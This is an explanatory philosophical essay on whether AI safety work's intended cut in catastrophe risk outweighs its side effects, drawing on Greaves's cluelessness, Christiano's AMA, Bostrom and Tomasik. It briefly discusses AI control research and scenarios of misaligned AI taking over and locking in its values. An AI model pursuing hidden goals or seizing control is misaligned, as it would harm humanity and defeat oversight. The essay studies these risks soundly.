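# Do the Intended Effects of AI Safety Work on Catastrophe Risk Outweigh Its Side Effects?

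## The claim and the concepts behind it

AI safety work is research, engineering and policy work meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of it is meant to prevent an AI catastrophe, which is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects caused by advanced AI. People who do this work often hold that its intended effect is large enough to outweigh all the consequences they cannot foresee. Critics reply that a single project changes the probability of catastrophe very little, and that its unintended consequences may be as large and in the opposite direction.

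Suppose a machine-learning researcher has an offer to join an alignment project. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and this team is building a test to catch models that pursue other goals. The direct effect of her joining is the intended change in the probability of AI catastrophe, brought about in the way the team planned: the test improves, a developer uses it to catch a dangerous system before release, and the probability falls slightly.

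Everything else that follows from her joining is a side effect, good or bad, foreseen or not. For example, the test might help engineers make models more obedient and therefore easier to sell, which would speed up progress in capabilities (what AI systems can do, as distinct from how safely they do it). Her move might draw students and money into a field whose members sometimes go on to found or staff companies that build the most powerful systems. The developer might cite the project to legislators as proof that the industry can regulate itself. And a test that gives a model real tools might go wrong and damage a stranger's computers. Some of these could also turn out well, for instance if the legislators required every developer to run the test. The project backfires if its side effects add more risk than the test removes, or if it does more harm than good overall.

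### Expected value and simple cluelessness

The usual tool for a choice like hers is expected value, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. D is the expected value that joining adds through its direct effect, and S is the expected value, positive or negative, that it adds through all its side effects. Joining is better than declining when D + S is greater than zero. If D is 5, she should join when S is −2 but not when S is −8.

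The difficulty is S, and *Cluelessness*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2016), shows how serious it is with a small example. Greaves pauses on her way home to help an old lady across the road. Both of them then reach every later point of their journeys at a different time, and they delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people were going to conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, and everything that child does traces back in part to the pause, so the help itself is a tiny part of what the act causes.

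Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to argue that the good and bad consequences of an act are unlikely to cancel. The sum of many independent effects, equal in size and random in sign, tends to drift away from zero, and its typical size grows with the square root of the number of effects. A hundred times as many effects make the typical total ten times as large. Nobody can therefore be much more than 50 per cent confident that helping will in fact turn out better than walking on.

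Greaves's solution is to compare expected value instead. Suppose the feared effect is an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century. For any story in which helping the old lady leads to the dictator, there is an exact counterpart in which walking past her does, and there is no reason to find either story more plausible. The principle of indifference assigns equal probability to possibilities when the evidence doesn't favor any of them, so both stories get the same probability p. If the dictator's harm is h, each option has an expected harm of p × h, and the difference is zero. Greaves uses the term "simple cluelessness" for this sort of ignorance, in which nothing suggests that one option's unforeseeable effects would be better than the other's. The choice can then be based on the foreseeable effects.

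The principle has a poor reputation among philosophers. James Lenman, whose earlier paper Greaves is answering, rejects it, and in its unrestricted form it contradicts itself. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf where every cover has a single colour, the principle gives red a probability of one half when the possibilities are divided into "red" and "not red", but 1/*n* when they are divided into *n* colours. Greaves accepts this but thinks it defeats only the unrestricted rule. Medical statisticians rely on some restricted version whenever they start from a flat prior, an initial assumption that favours no hypothesis, and she considers the matched stories about the dictator an equally clear case for using one.

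A later discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, keeps the distinction but finds her condition for simple cases too strict even for the example of helping an old lady across the road. Helping the old lady does change the probability of befriending her or falling in love with her son. He requires only that there be no reason to expect one option's unforeseeable effects to be substantially better, and he links simple cases to effects that a slight change in circumstances would have prevented. This looser condition seems right for the researcher too, since taking any job changes many small probabilities.

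### Complex cluelessness

Her four side effects do not come in matched pairs. There is a specific story about how a better test would speed up capabilities, and no mirror image in which turning down the job speeds them up by the same means. For such cases Greaves has the term complex cluelessness, and she sets three conditions:

- There are reasons to think that one option's unforeseeable effects would systematically tend to be much better than the other's.
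- There are also reasons to think the opposite.
- It is unclear how to weigh the two sets of reasons against each other.

The principle of indifference does not help here, because the reasons on the two sides differ in kind. Inconclusive arguments for and against a proposition do not make it 50 per cent likely. Greaves explores a model in which a person in this position holds a set of probability functions instead of one, though she leaves open whether the usual single function would be enough.

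Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, an unusually well-regarded charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money or time, often give to it. When she wrote, the standard calculation of its benefits counted the malaria deaths that the nets prevented among children under five. A child who survives also adds one person to the population for some decades and may later have children, and lower child mortality may itself change how many children families have. There are serious arguments on each side about whether a larger population is good. Greaves also mentions Emily Clough's worry that when outsiders pay for front-line health care, citizens may put less pressure on their own governments to provide it.

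In *Evidence, cluelessness, and the long term*, a talk to students, Greaves (2020) returns to the bednets and asks whether better accounting would solve the problem. By then GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, had added non-fatal illness, stillbirths and treatment costs to its analysis, along with two downsides, lost immunity and insecticide resistance in mosquitoes. Greaves applauds this but thinks it adds only slightly to what we know. The net gives one person perhaps 60 more years of life, but its effect on population could last thousands of generations. She therefore expects the effects left out of the analysis to dominate, even in expected value, and she does not know whether those effects are good or bad.

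The talk also divides the uncounted effects into two kinds. Knock-on effects follow from the intended effect, as when longer schooling changes a country's economy. What Greaves calls side effects in the talk come about in other ways. Both kinds are side effects in the broader sense that applies to the alignment researcher, and the knock-on kind is easy to overlook in her case. If her work helps humanity survive, its consequences include whatever the survivors go on to do, which could be terrible.

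### The turn to the long run

Greaves considers five responses in the talk: refine the analysis, give up on effective altruism, make bold guesses about everything down to the end of time, ignore whatever nobody can estimate, or "go longtermist", choosing projects for their effect on the very long-run future. She calls the last "probably my favourite one" and tentatively says that considerations of cluelessness "favour longtermism rather than undermining it". She argues that if most of the value of any act lies in the far future, donors should look for acts whose far-future effects they have at least some clue about, and bednets are not among them. She suggests reducing the chance of premature human extinction, or improving political institutions that will last. She ends by saying that there are "very hard questions here" and that the subject needs more research.

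Greaves claims less in a long interview published the same month, *Hilary Greaves on Pascal’s mugging, strong longtermism* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). She says cluelessness should make both longtermists and people who favour short-term projects less confident, so it is neither a special objection to longtermism nor an argument for it. She says there will be "matters of degree" in how safe different choices are from cluelessness. She agrees that uncertainty generally grows with distance in time, and that longtermists look for places where it stops growing because something has become locked in. Extinction is the plainest case. Another would be the values built into an extremely powerful AI system, since such a system need not die and might not change its values as people do. She finds it plausible but "very non-obvious" that cluelessness favours actions that look good on a wide range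 of assumptions.

In 2020 Greaves leaned towards the view that work on extinction is less subject to complex cluelessness, but she does not say that such work is entirely free of it.

### The claim and the objection

Defenders of AI safety work can build a stronger argument on this, that targeted work on AI catastrophe escapes complex cluelessness because its direct effect is large and its direction known. The effect is large because the loss would be permanent. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley argue in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that an action's effect on the distant future often matters more than anything else about it, given how many people could yet live. On that view, even a small cut in the probability of extinction is worth a great deal. The direction is known because the team works on the failure itself. A test for hidden goals could prevent a disaster caused by hidden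 goals in an obvious way, while a bednet has no comparable connection with the far future. The only remaining worry is that the world is complicated and anything could happen, which applies just as much to turning the job down. A contributor to a 2021 online discussion, *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, compares the situation to that of a firefighter, who doesn't hold back from hosing a burning wall just because wet walls might have unknown consequences. The contributor, who is discussing futures with suffering on an enormous scale (s-risks), adds that people do have a duty to search hard for specific dangers. On this argument, D in the sum above is large and positive, and S is close to zero in expectation, however large the actual side effects turn out to be.

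The objection is that "anything could happen" misdescribes S, because the known ways safety work might do harm are specific: faster capabilities, new competitors, a more respectable industry and weaker regulation. These affect the probability of catastrophe, as the direct effect does, and one researcher's share of the direct effect may be so small that any one of them could match it. There are also specific routes to unplanned benefits, and there is no agreed way to add up all these effects, so Greaves's three conditions hold. Friederich makes the general version of this argument against her turn to the long run. He reasons that anyone who can influence the distant future must do so through fairly dependable chains of cause and effect, and that several such chains run at once and interfere with one another. For example, cutting nuclear stockpiles could make a first strike more tempting. Cautious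 AI developers who race to beat careless rivals could bring about general AI before anyone has a workable agreement on how to keep it aligned.

That last example concerns people who build the most powerful systems, and it does not obviously extend to someone who builds a test for them. It also describes a mechanism without estimating the size of its effect. Friederich grants that a focus on the long run is at least defensible if the risks to humanity's survival are now much higher than they used to be, but he disputes the idea that this focus gets rid of complex cluelessness. He thinks the worry can be answered for bednets, because researchers can go through a charity's record and check the suspected harms one by one. They have much less to check when the work aims to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened.

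### Three questions

People in this dispute tend to conflate three questions: how large the direct effect is, how large the side effects are, and what to do when nobody knows the size of the side effects.

The size of the direct effect depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is, how much of that probability safety work can remove, and how much one more person or project adds. The evidence includes numerical estimates, experiments on whether a method does what its designers want, and expert judgment where there is nothing to measure. A method that works in the laboratory reduces the risk only if a developer also uses it on a system that could cause a catastrophe.

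The evidence on side effects is more mixed. Experimenters can apply a safety method to a model and measure what else changes. Case histories can trace how the field grew and which companies came out of it, though nobody can observe what would have happened without the safety researchers. Lobbying and legislation leave a public record. Incident reports document the harm that safety tests have done to outsiders. They can establish that a side effect is real while giving little indication of its size relative to the direct effect. Surveys can measure how likely researchers think it is that their own work does damage.

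How to act under ignorance is a question about rational choice, and it has to be answered mostly by conceptual argument. Measurements affect the answer only by changing how much ignorance remains.

Both sides tend to conflate separate questions. The firefighter comparison assumes that no side effect has a plausible path to serious harm, which is what the critics dispute. Friederich concludes that attempts to shape the long-run future are "prone to backfiring" because they are hard to predict. But not knowing whether an effect will be good or bad doesn't make harm likely.

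Even if all three of Greaves's conditions hold for the alignment researcher, that does not show that the researcher should turn the offer down. Greaves notes that the conditions also hold for everyday decisions, such as "which job to accept". People make such decisions with incomplete guidance and some arbitrariness, and few feel paralysed. Greaves concludes that either the unease about charity is exaggerated or the three conditions do not capture its source.

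## Do high stakes favour the intended effect?

Two arguments support the claim that the researcher's direct effect outweighs her side effects. The argument from targeting is that someone who picks her work for its effect on one outcome should change that outcome more than she changes anything else by accident. This is a good argument, though it is stronger for some kinds of safety work than for others. The argument from stakes is that an AI catastrophe would destroy so much that changing its probability matters more than her other effects. This argument is much weaker, because most of the side effects that critics worry about also change the probability of catastrophe, so high stakes make those side effects matter more too.

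### The argument from targeting

The main statement of this argument is an aside in a forum comment. In April 2021 readers of the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for technical researchers, put questions to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. One of them asked him to suppose that in a hundred years his research has clearly turned out to be bad for the long-term future, and to say what had happened. Christiano (2021), in *AMA* (short for "ask me anything"), gave five possible stories, roughly from the most plausible to the least:

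- He crowded out people who would have done better work on alignment, or made the field look confused, or made it look as if someone had it under control.
- He argued persuasively for conclusions that were wrong.
- He gave social cover to irresponsible projects that wanted to pass as contributions to alignment.
- He made people less worried, so they invested less in alignment.
- His methods brought dangerous AI sooner, because developers needed them to build anything powerful or because the promise of control made building it more attractive.

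Christiano then added that for anyone making a serious effort to do good, "work doesn't matter" is typically a far bigger worry than "work was net bad". He makes an exception for the average project in the world, whose harms he thinks are fairly large relative to its benefits. He suspects that people who dwell on large downsides are making "a huge quantitative error", because changing the world a lot usually takes a lot of effort and people seldom do it by accident. On this view, the alignment researcher should worry mostly that nobody will use her test.

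He doesn't give the estimates that fail to add up, but he does offer one comparison. Even if he worked full time on advancing AI, he would be a small part of that effort, whereas he is a much larger part of the work that people would miss if the field went faster. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100,000 people advance AI and add 5 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, while 1,000 people work on safety and remove 1 percentage point. If everyone within each group contributes equally, one safety researcher reduces the probability by 10 in a million. If she also speeds up AI by a tenth as much as an ordinary capabilities worker, she adds 0.05 in a million. The benefit is 200 times the harm, and she would have to speed up AI as much as 20 capabilities workers to cancel it.

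A reader replied that if people who worry about AI are right, they probably understand something about its development that most machine-learning researchers have got wrong, and so could advance the field far more than their numbers suggest. That is believable for a person who finds a method everybody adopts, but harder to believe of safety researchers on average, since a thousand of them would have to do the work of 20,000 capabilities staff.

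Side effects can more easily cancel the intended effect if safety work achieves little. If the whole safety effort removed only 0.005 percentage points of risk, one researcher's share would be 0.05 in a million, and the same small spillover would cancel it exactly. Christiano accepts the general point. He is comfortable with the expected costs and benefits unless alignment work isn't helping much, in which case he has more important reasons to stop. This is a reasonable answer about his own career, but work with almost no direct effect can still be harmful overall, because its side effects then determine whether it does good or harm.

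Comparing numbers of people also addresses only the last of his five stories. The others involve effects on the safety effort itself or on how worried people are, and a prominent researcher can have a large influence on these. In the invented example, if such a researcher draws 50 of the 1,000 into work that makes each of them a fifth less useful, the loss is ten times what one researcher's own work adds. Persuasion can also help. Christiano says that if he is 80 per cent sure of something and convinces others, there is still a 20 per cent chance that he has pushed them in the wrong direction. He would still expect to help on balance, provided that his confidence is well founded and that errors do no more harm than successes do good.

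He makes exceptions for people who try to grab political power or influence and for projects that undermine other people's plans, because he thinks the balance between intended effects and side effects is often different in those cases. So the comment supports a technical researcher more than a lobbyist, even when both are trying to prevent the same catastrophe.

Aiming to reduce catastrophe risk doesn't guarantee the direction or size of the work's total effect. *Safeguarding the Safeguards*, a paper for institutions that support alignment, describes four problems that could make efforts to support alignment increase large-scale AI risks, and suggests ways to mitigate each. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, says that to be beneficial overall, the work must move its target in the intended direction without changing other things enough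 to outweigh that. His example is AI control, which is research on preventing AI systems from doing damage even if they are trying to. Control methods might make companies complacent about misaligned systems, or the work might raise the risk of extinction from another cause, such as a war between great powers.

DiGiovanni assumes that control work could change the probability that AI takes over and locks in its own values by anything from a cut of 2 percentage points to a rise of 1. He says he made up the numbers to illustrate how little anyone knows. They illustrate a reversal of the intended effect but give no reason to expect one. Christiano's scepticism is about how much room to leave for accidental harm, which neither he nor DiGiovanni measures.

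### What the value of the future multiplies

The argument from stakes tries to make such measurements unnecessary. Let p be the probability of an AI catastrophe, V the average value of the future if humanity avoids one, and N the near-term value that people get either way. If the world after a catastrophe has a value of zero, expected value is

(1 − p)V + N.

When a project changes all three by small amounts, the change in expected value is approximately

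−V × (change in p) + (1 − p) × (change in V) + (change in N).

The usual source for the size of V is "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He supposes that ten billion people could live around an average star. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars, so it could hold about 10²³ people at once. Existential risk is the risk of a loss on the scale of an AI catastrophe, from any cause. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom reckons that cutting this risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than 10 million years. He concludes that utilitarians, who want as much total welfare as possible, can simplify their aim to minimising existential risk.

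If V is anywhere near that large, it swamps N. But V also multiplies every change in p, including the accidental ones.

Suppose p is 10 per cent, V is a billion units, and a project lowers p by one in a million. The project's direct effect is worth 1,000 units. The table adds one side effect at a time to that direct effect, then repeats the sum with V a thousand times larger.

| Direct effect plus | Total if V is 1 billion | Total if V is 1 trillion |
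|---|---:|---:|
| no side effect | +1,000 | +1,000,000 |
| a rise in p of 0.4 in a million | +600 | +600,000 |
| a rise in p of 2 in a million | −1,000 | −1,000,000 |
| a fall in V of one part in a million | +100 | +100,000 |
| a near-term loss of 5,000 units | −4,000 | +995,000 |

Higher stakes help the project's benefit outweigh only the near-term loss, not side effects that raise p. A side effect that adds 0.4 in a million to p leaves 60 per cent of the benefit at either value of V. One that adds 2 in a million makes the project harmful at either value, and the harm is a thousand times greater at the higher one.

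The fall in V behaves the same way. The loss it causes is slightly smaller than the gain from the direct effect, because it matters only in the 90 per cent of cases where humanity avoids the catastrophe. If V fell by 1.2 parts in a million instead, the project would do net harm, however large V is. The project would also do net harm if V fell by one part in a million and p rose by 0.4 in a million, although neither change would be enough alone.

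Dividing the formula by V shows why. The near-term term becomes (change in N)/V, which shrinks towards zero as V grows. The change in p stays the same, and the change in V becomes a proportion of V. When V is enormous, the project does good if the intended cut in p is larger than the accidental rise in p plus (1 − p) times the proportional fall in V. All of these are small fractions, and Bostrom's figure of 10²³ people doesn't help us estimate them.

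Christiano also uses fractions to assess alignment work. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he asks what share of the expected future humanity loses by "messing up alignment", and how strongly that share responds to extra effort. This gives the direct effect as a proportion of the future. A fair comparison needs the side effects in the same units, so it is a mistake to multiply only the direct effect by a huge V. Even a precise numerical estimate of the direct effect cannot show that the work does good overall without some estimate of its unintended effects on p and V.

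High stakes are a reason to care more about p and V than about N, and so to consider AI safety work even when other projects offer a more certain near-term benefit. They also make it worth spending time and money to find out whether a particular project raises or lowers p.

The formula assumes that V is positive and that a catastrophe leaves nothing of value. DiGiovanni thinks it is unclear whether space colonisation by humans would be better than colonisation by misaligned AI, given how many forms each could take. If the world after a catastrophe has value C, each unit of probability cut from p gains V − C instead of V, which is a loss when C is larger than V. *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, the online discussion that supplied the firefighter comparison, raises the related problem that preventing extinction increases some risks of suffering on an enormous scale.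 V is an average over surviving futures, so it already includes the terrible ones. If they outweigh the good ones, V is negative and a successful safety project does harm, which increases with the size of the future.

### Which side effects the stakes make negligible

If V is positive, the stakes remove some side effects from the calculation but do not reduce others, depending on which term of the formula each side effect changes.

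Most of the dangers critics describe, from faster capabilities to weaker regulation, change p, and so do some of the unplanned benefits. Increasing V does not make any of these effects small relative to the direct effect.

Other side effects change V, the quality of the futures in which humanity avoids an AI catastrophe. Methods that make AI systems obedient might help a cruel government keep power indefinitely. Because p counts only AI catastrophes, V also depends on the chance that humanity avoids one and then destroys itself in a war. A researcher who lowers p but makes such a war more likely also lowers V, and the two changes have opposite effects on the value of the future.

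The philosopher Nick Beckstead called lasting changes of this sort "trajectory changes". Leaving aside changes that come from preventing an existential catastrophe, *Past and future trajectory changes* gives three conditions for a trajectory change: its effects must last extremely long, must not be ones that would have happened a little later anyway, and must matter morally. These conditions exclude many changes. For example, if legislators pass a weak AI law because of the project and replace it five years later, the law might affect p during those years, but it probably doesn't change V.

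Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, objects that the size of the future doesn't by itself make reducing existential risk the best way to improve it. Preventing extinction would be better than making the future one millionth better, but people can choose only between projects, not between these results. A project that cuts the probability of extinction by one in a million has an expected value close to that of a project that improves every surviving future by a millionth. The same reasoning applies to harm, so a loss of one millionth of V is no more far-fetched than the direct effect in the table.

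Bostrom replied to Beckstead that his concept of existential risk already covers many trajectory changes, since getting permanently stuck in a very bad state counts as an existential catastrophe. He also mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would converge on the best path over time. If they do, a modest side effect on values or institutions would eventually fade and hardly change V. Bostrom agreed that the calculation becomes more complicated if futures vary continuously between very bad and very good. How much side effects on V matter depends heavily on whether good futures converge, which is unresolved.

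High stakes make side effects negligible only when those effects change N alone. The researcher might earn less, or give up a job in medicine where she would have helped some patients. Users might save a few hours with a more obedient chatbot. These effects can matter a great deal to the people concerned, and someone who thinks people have rights against being harmed may refuse to include them in a sum at all. But if they are included, they are tiny compared with an enormous V.

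A short delay in the benefits of AI is almost as negligible. It lowers V, but by Bostrom's exchange rate a one-in-a-million cut in existential risk is worth a delay of over a thousand years. The benefit of speeding AI up by six months is also trivial. But the speed-up could still be very important if someone needed those six months to make a dangerous system safe, because it would then change p.

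One event can have effects of every kind. If a safety test damages a stranger's computers, the repair bill is part of N. The accident could also lead a government to restrict AI development, or it could discredit safety testing, and either result might change p by more than the original test did. The size of the repair bill doesn't indicate how much p would change.

### Do near-term projects have long-term side effects?

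Brian Tomasik, a writer on altruism, argues in *Why Charities Usually Don't Differ Astronomically in Expected Cost-Effectiveness* (2014) against claims that shaping the far future is 10³⁰ times as important as present-day work. Such claims assume that only a few actions affect the nature of the first superintelligence and the settlement of space. Tomasik replies that everything affects them a little, through money, ideas, training and people who move between causes. For one set of actions to matter 10³⁰ times less than another, nearly all these indirect effects would have to cancel with extreme precision. He guesses that many charities differ in expected effectiveness by at most 10 to 100 times, and by less than about 5 times within the same field.

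In his example, charity A scores 1,000 on its main purpose and charity B scores 1, so A looks a thousand times better. Their indirect effects are 10, 40 and −20 for A, and 0.5, 6.5 and −1 for B. Adding these gives totals of 1,030 and 7, which makes A only about 147 times better.

In Tomasik's example, the well-aimed charity, A, does almost all its good by the intended route. Its indirect effects add up to 30, just 3 per cent of its direct effect. A loses most of its advantage over B because B's indirect effects come to 6, six times B's direct effect. If B had no indirect effects, A would be 1,030 times better, slightly more than before indirect effects were counted. Tomasik therefore gives a good reason to doubt that near-term charities are worthless for the long term, but hardly any reason to think that the side effects of a targeted project exceed its direct effect.

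In a comment eight years later, Tomasik stressed that his argument concerns the size of a charity's total impact, not whether that impact is good or bad. He expects that many charities do net harm through their side effects. In his view, a project that looks a thousand times more important than a bednet charity could turn out to be 50 times more important and harmful.

Another part of Tomasik's essay is a better challenge to the argument from targeting. It compares spending money to pulling up a piece of dough, which tugs on the rest of the dough and most strongly on whatever is nearby. An alignment team is very close to the other influences on p (powerful models, the engineers who build them and the companies that sell them), whereas a bednet charity is far from them. Choosing work close to the source of the risk should therefore increase its accidental effects on p as well as its direct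 effect. Christiano's argument that it takes effort to change the world a lot is convincing for distant side effects, such as an alignment test transforming agriculture. It is less convincing for speeding up and enlarging the AI industry, because many other people are already working on that and may need only a useful method or a new recruit.

Tomasik's history of AI safety includes a case where the indirect effect may have been larger than the direct one. In 2014 he guessed that the world was spending about $1 million a year on the technical problem of controlling advanced AI. With so few people involved, each dollar seemed to achieve a huge amount. But he expected the topic to become a recognised part of computer science, so the early technical work would be a tiny portion of the total, and much of it would have happened later anyway. By late 2017 he thought this prediction had largely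 come true. He suggested that the most important result of early work was arguably to help the topic go mainstream, which made its value "mainly indirect". That result was a side effect for a researcher who only wanted to solve a technical problem, though not for someone who set out to build the field, and it possibly mattered more than the research itself. Whether it lowered p depends on what the larger field went on to do.

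Tomasik adds indirect effects to direct ones. A reply by Ben West, *Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014), questions this. If total impact is instead the direct impact D multiplied by a factor F for its wider consequences, a charity with a thousand times the expected direct impact of another also has a thousand times the expected total impact. West cites the linearity of expectations for this, but it also requires that D and F be uncorrelated and that the average F be the same for both charities. Multiplication seems right for some side effects of safety work, because a method that controls a model better may be more commercially useful and may therefore speed up the industry more.

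A multiplying factor F would preserve a large gap between projects, but it could still make their net effect harmful. In the table, F is 0.6 if p rises by 0.4 in a million, and −1 if p rises by 2 in a million. If F is negative, a researcher who makes her method ten times as effective does ten times as much harm. If the side effect is instead a fixed amount added to the intended effect, as in Tomasik's model, she could hope to outweigh it by doing better work.

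Tomasik also said in his later comment that the gaps between charities could be larger if a small group will have far more influence over the future than most of society, and if that group can be identified in advance and is not already very well known. Some AI safety researchers believe they are in or near such a group. If they are right, both their work and their mistakes have an unusually large effect on p compared with most charity.

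## Do many small side effects cancel out?

A safety project close to the source of the risk is likely to have many accidental effects on p, the probability of an AI catastrophe. Its defenders can reply that these side effects cancel out. They could mean that the effects have an expected value of zero, because the evidence gives no more reason to expect harm than benefit. They could also mean that the actual sum will be close to zero, because there are many effects and each is small. The first claim doesn't imply the second, since the actual sum is often large even when its expected value is zero. A defender who goes by expected value needs only the first claim, but it is false if the side effects lean towards harm, and a slight lean can be enough to outweigh the intended benefit.

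### Two claims about cancelling

*Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments* (DiGiovanni, 2026) quotes the philosopher William MacAskill making the claim about expectation. His example is that any action changes who gets born over the coming thousands of years. He grants that an action has a large chance of doing harm through such "weird butterfly effects", but says an equal chance of doing more good than expected cancels this out, so people can go back to what they can estimate.

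Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher whom DiGiovanni also quotes, makes a similar point about black swans, meaning surprises that nobody has pictured. If Soares has no idea what the surprises will look like, and no reason to think they make some event more or less likely, he leaves his probability for the event unchanged, even though he doesn't think that unknown effects are small. He does become less sure of what his probability will be in future.

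Earlier philosophers also defended the claim that the actual effects are small. G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that after enough time an act leaves only trifling changes spread over a wide area, and J. J. C. Smart compared an act's remote effects to the furthest ripples on a pond. Greaves rejects this view because an act that changes who is born in one generation changes even more births in the next.

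In *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2006) writes that "we cannot count on all or even most perturbations to cancel out". He imagines a distant ancestor of Hitler stopping to pick an extra daisy. Much of what followed from the delay could have balanced out, he argues, and Europe would still have had a very different history. A few individuals matter enormously, and the daisy could have changed whether one of them was born. Greaves and Friederich both associate Cowen with the idea that long-run effects balance out, but his paper doesn't rely on it.

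### The arithmetic

Suppose the alignment researcher's test lowers p by 1 in a million, and her work has 100 side effects that each raise or lower p by 0.1 in a million. Measured in millionths, with reductions in risk counted as positive, the direct benefit is 1 and each side effect is +0.1 or −0.1.

If each side effect has size *s* and is equally likely to be good or bad, its average is zero and its variance (the average squared distance from the average) is *s*². The variances of independent effects add up, so the total of *n* effects has a variance of *ns*² and a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of *s*√*n*. Here *s* is 0.1 and *n* is 100, so the standard deviation is 0.1 × 10 = 1, as large as the benefit. The project does harm overall if the side effects add up to less than −1, which has a probability of about 16 per cent under a normal approximation.

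Now suppose the side effects tend to go the same way. Correlation, written r, measures this on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always match. Every effect forms a pair with each of the *n* − 1 others, and these pairs add *n*(*n* − 1)rs² to the variance, which becomes

*n*s²(1 + (*n* − 1)r).

A weak correlation of 0.1 raises the variance from 1 to 10.9 and the standard deviation to 3.3. The chance of net harm rises to about 38 per cent.

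Side effects don't cancel out on average if they are biased towards harm or benefit. If *n* side effects have an expected value of *m* each, their expected sum is *nm*. Suppose a project has an intended effect of +1 and 100 side effects of size 0.1, each with a 60 per cent chance of being harmful and a 40 per cent chance of being helpful. Then *m* is −0.02, the side effects have an expected sum of −2, and the project as a whole has an expected value of −1.

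| 100 side effects of 0.1 each | Standard deviation of their sum | Chance of net harm | Expected value including the benefit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent, no bias | 1.0 | 16% | +1 |
| Correlation of 0.1, no bias | 3.3 | 38% | +1 |
| Independent, 60% likely to be harmful | 1.0 | 85% | −1 |

The expected value is the same in the first two rows because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whether or not the items are related. Correlation raises the probability of very bad and very good totals by the same amount. If r were 1, the side effects would act as a single side effect of +10 or −10. The project would then be worth either 11 or −9 with equal probability, so its expected value would still be +1.

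The first row may look more reassuring than Greaves's conclusion that nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident an act will turn out for the better, because it has fewer side effects. With a million independent side effects of 0.1 each, the standard deviation is 100 and the chance of net harm is 49.6 per cent, although the expected value is still +1.

If side effects are independent, many small ones are less likely to outweigh the benefit than a few large ones. Suppose each of the 100 side effects is replaced by 100 effects a hundredth of the size. The standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.1, and the chance that they outweigh the benefit is practically zero. But if the smaller effects have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation only falls from 3.3 to 3.2. And if 60 per cent of them are harmful, the expected value is still −1.

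In this example the side effects would move p by 10 if they all went the same way, so even a slight bias, such as a split of 55 harmful to 45 helpful, would cancel a benefit of 1. If they could move p by only 2 in total, the split would have to be 75 to 25, and if they could move it by less than 1, they couldn't cancel the benefit even if all were harmful. Christiano believes that accidental effects are usually small compared with intended ones. If he is right, the researcher hardly needs the claim that side effects cancel, which matters most to people who think those effects are large.

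The example also assumes that all the side effects are the same size. If one of them were 5 instead of 0.1, with an even chance of being good or bad, it would almost alone determine whether the project did harm. This is the statistical version of Cowen's daisy. For example, the project might draw a student into the field who later runs a leading AI company, and thousands of minor effects would not cancel out the effect of that.

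### Is an expected value of zero enough?

James Lenman, whose 2000 paper started much of this debate, doubts that people can treat huge unknown consequences as if they were zero. In his main example, as Cowen retells it, Allied commanders must choose between two beaches for the D-Day landings. One beach is probably far better than the other, but they have no idea which. They know only that landing at beach A will break a dog's leg. Lenman thinks this gives them at best an extremely weak reason to choose beach B, because the unknown difference between the beaches would matter far more than the dog's injury.

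An online essay with the same title as Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, replies that a reason's strength depends on "the size of the drop, not the size of the ocean", so saving a life is worth one life whatever else is at stake. Likewise, in the table, the direct benefit adds 1 to the expected value whether the standard deviation is 1 or 3.3.

Lenman also calls it sophistry to treat a zero from knowing that an act has no important consequences the same as a zero from total ignorance of massive ones. The essay answers that the difference should affect what people feel and how much they want to learn, but not which option they choose if they can't learn anything more. This is right, but learning more can be valuable. If the researcher in the example knew the sum of her side effects in advance, she could turn the job down whenever the project's total effect was negative.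 That would add about 0.08 to the expected value if the side effects were independent. With a correlation of 0.1, it would add about 0.9, nearly as much as the project itself is worth. So even when correlated side effects don't count against a project, they can be a strong reason to investigate before starting it.

The claim that the expected value is zero also needs defending. Lenman objects that it depends on the principle of indifference. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) concedes that nobody can defend the principle independently, but argues that practical rationality would collapse without it. According to the online essay, no principle is needed, because a critic who says that the rescued child might be an ancestor of a future Hitler has given no reason to think the risk is higher if the child lives. Greaves has a stronger argument, which is that without some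 form of the principle, nobody could criticise a person who was 90 per cent sure that helping an old lady would lead to a particular disaster but admitted having no reason to think so.

Cowen instead thinks Lenman's example works because people make rough comparisons. If someone judges Mozart and Beethoven roughly equal, discovering one more short piano piece by Beethoven needn't change that judgment, though discovering fifty new symphonies probably should. The dog's leg is likewise too minor to decide between the beaches. But if landing at beach A would kill a hundred civilians, and the commanders had no other reason to prefer either beach, they should obviously choose beach B. Cowen concludes that uncertainty about the long run makes small benefits less important, but that large ones still matter. His clearest example is a terrorist with a nuclear bomb in Manhattan, whom everyone should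 try to stop even though the survivors might include the ancestor of a future Hitler.

Preventing an AI catastrophe would be a large benefit by anyone's standard, but the researcher can't count on it as the commanders can count on saving the civilians, because her work changes the probability only very slightly. Her situation is closer to another of Cowen's examples, in which the commanders know that beach A is better if there is a windstorm, which is unlikely, and have no idea which beach is better otherwise. He says they should choose A, because even slight knowledge about the main outcome is enough when everything else is equal. For the researcher, everything else may not be equal. If the commanders also knew that beach B was better in fog, they would have to compare the chances of wind and fog before choosing.

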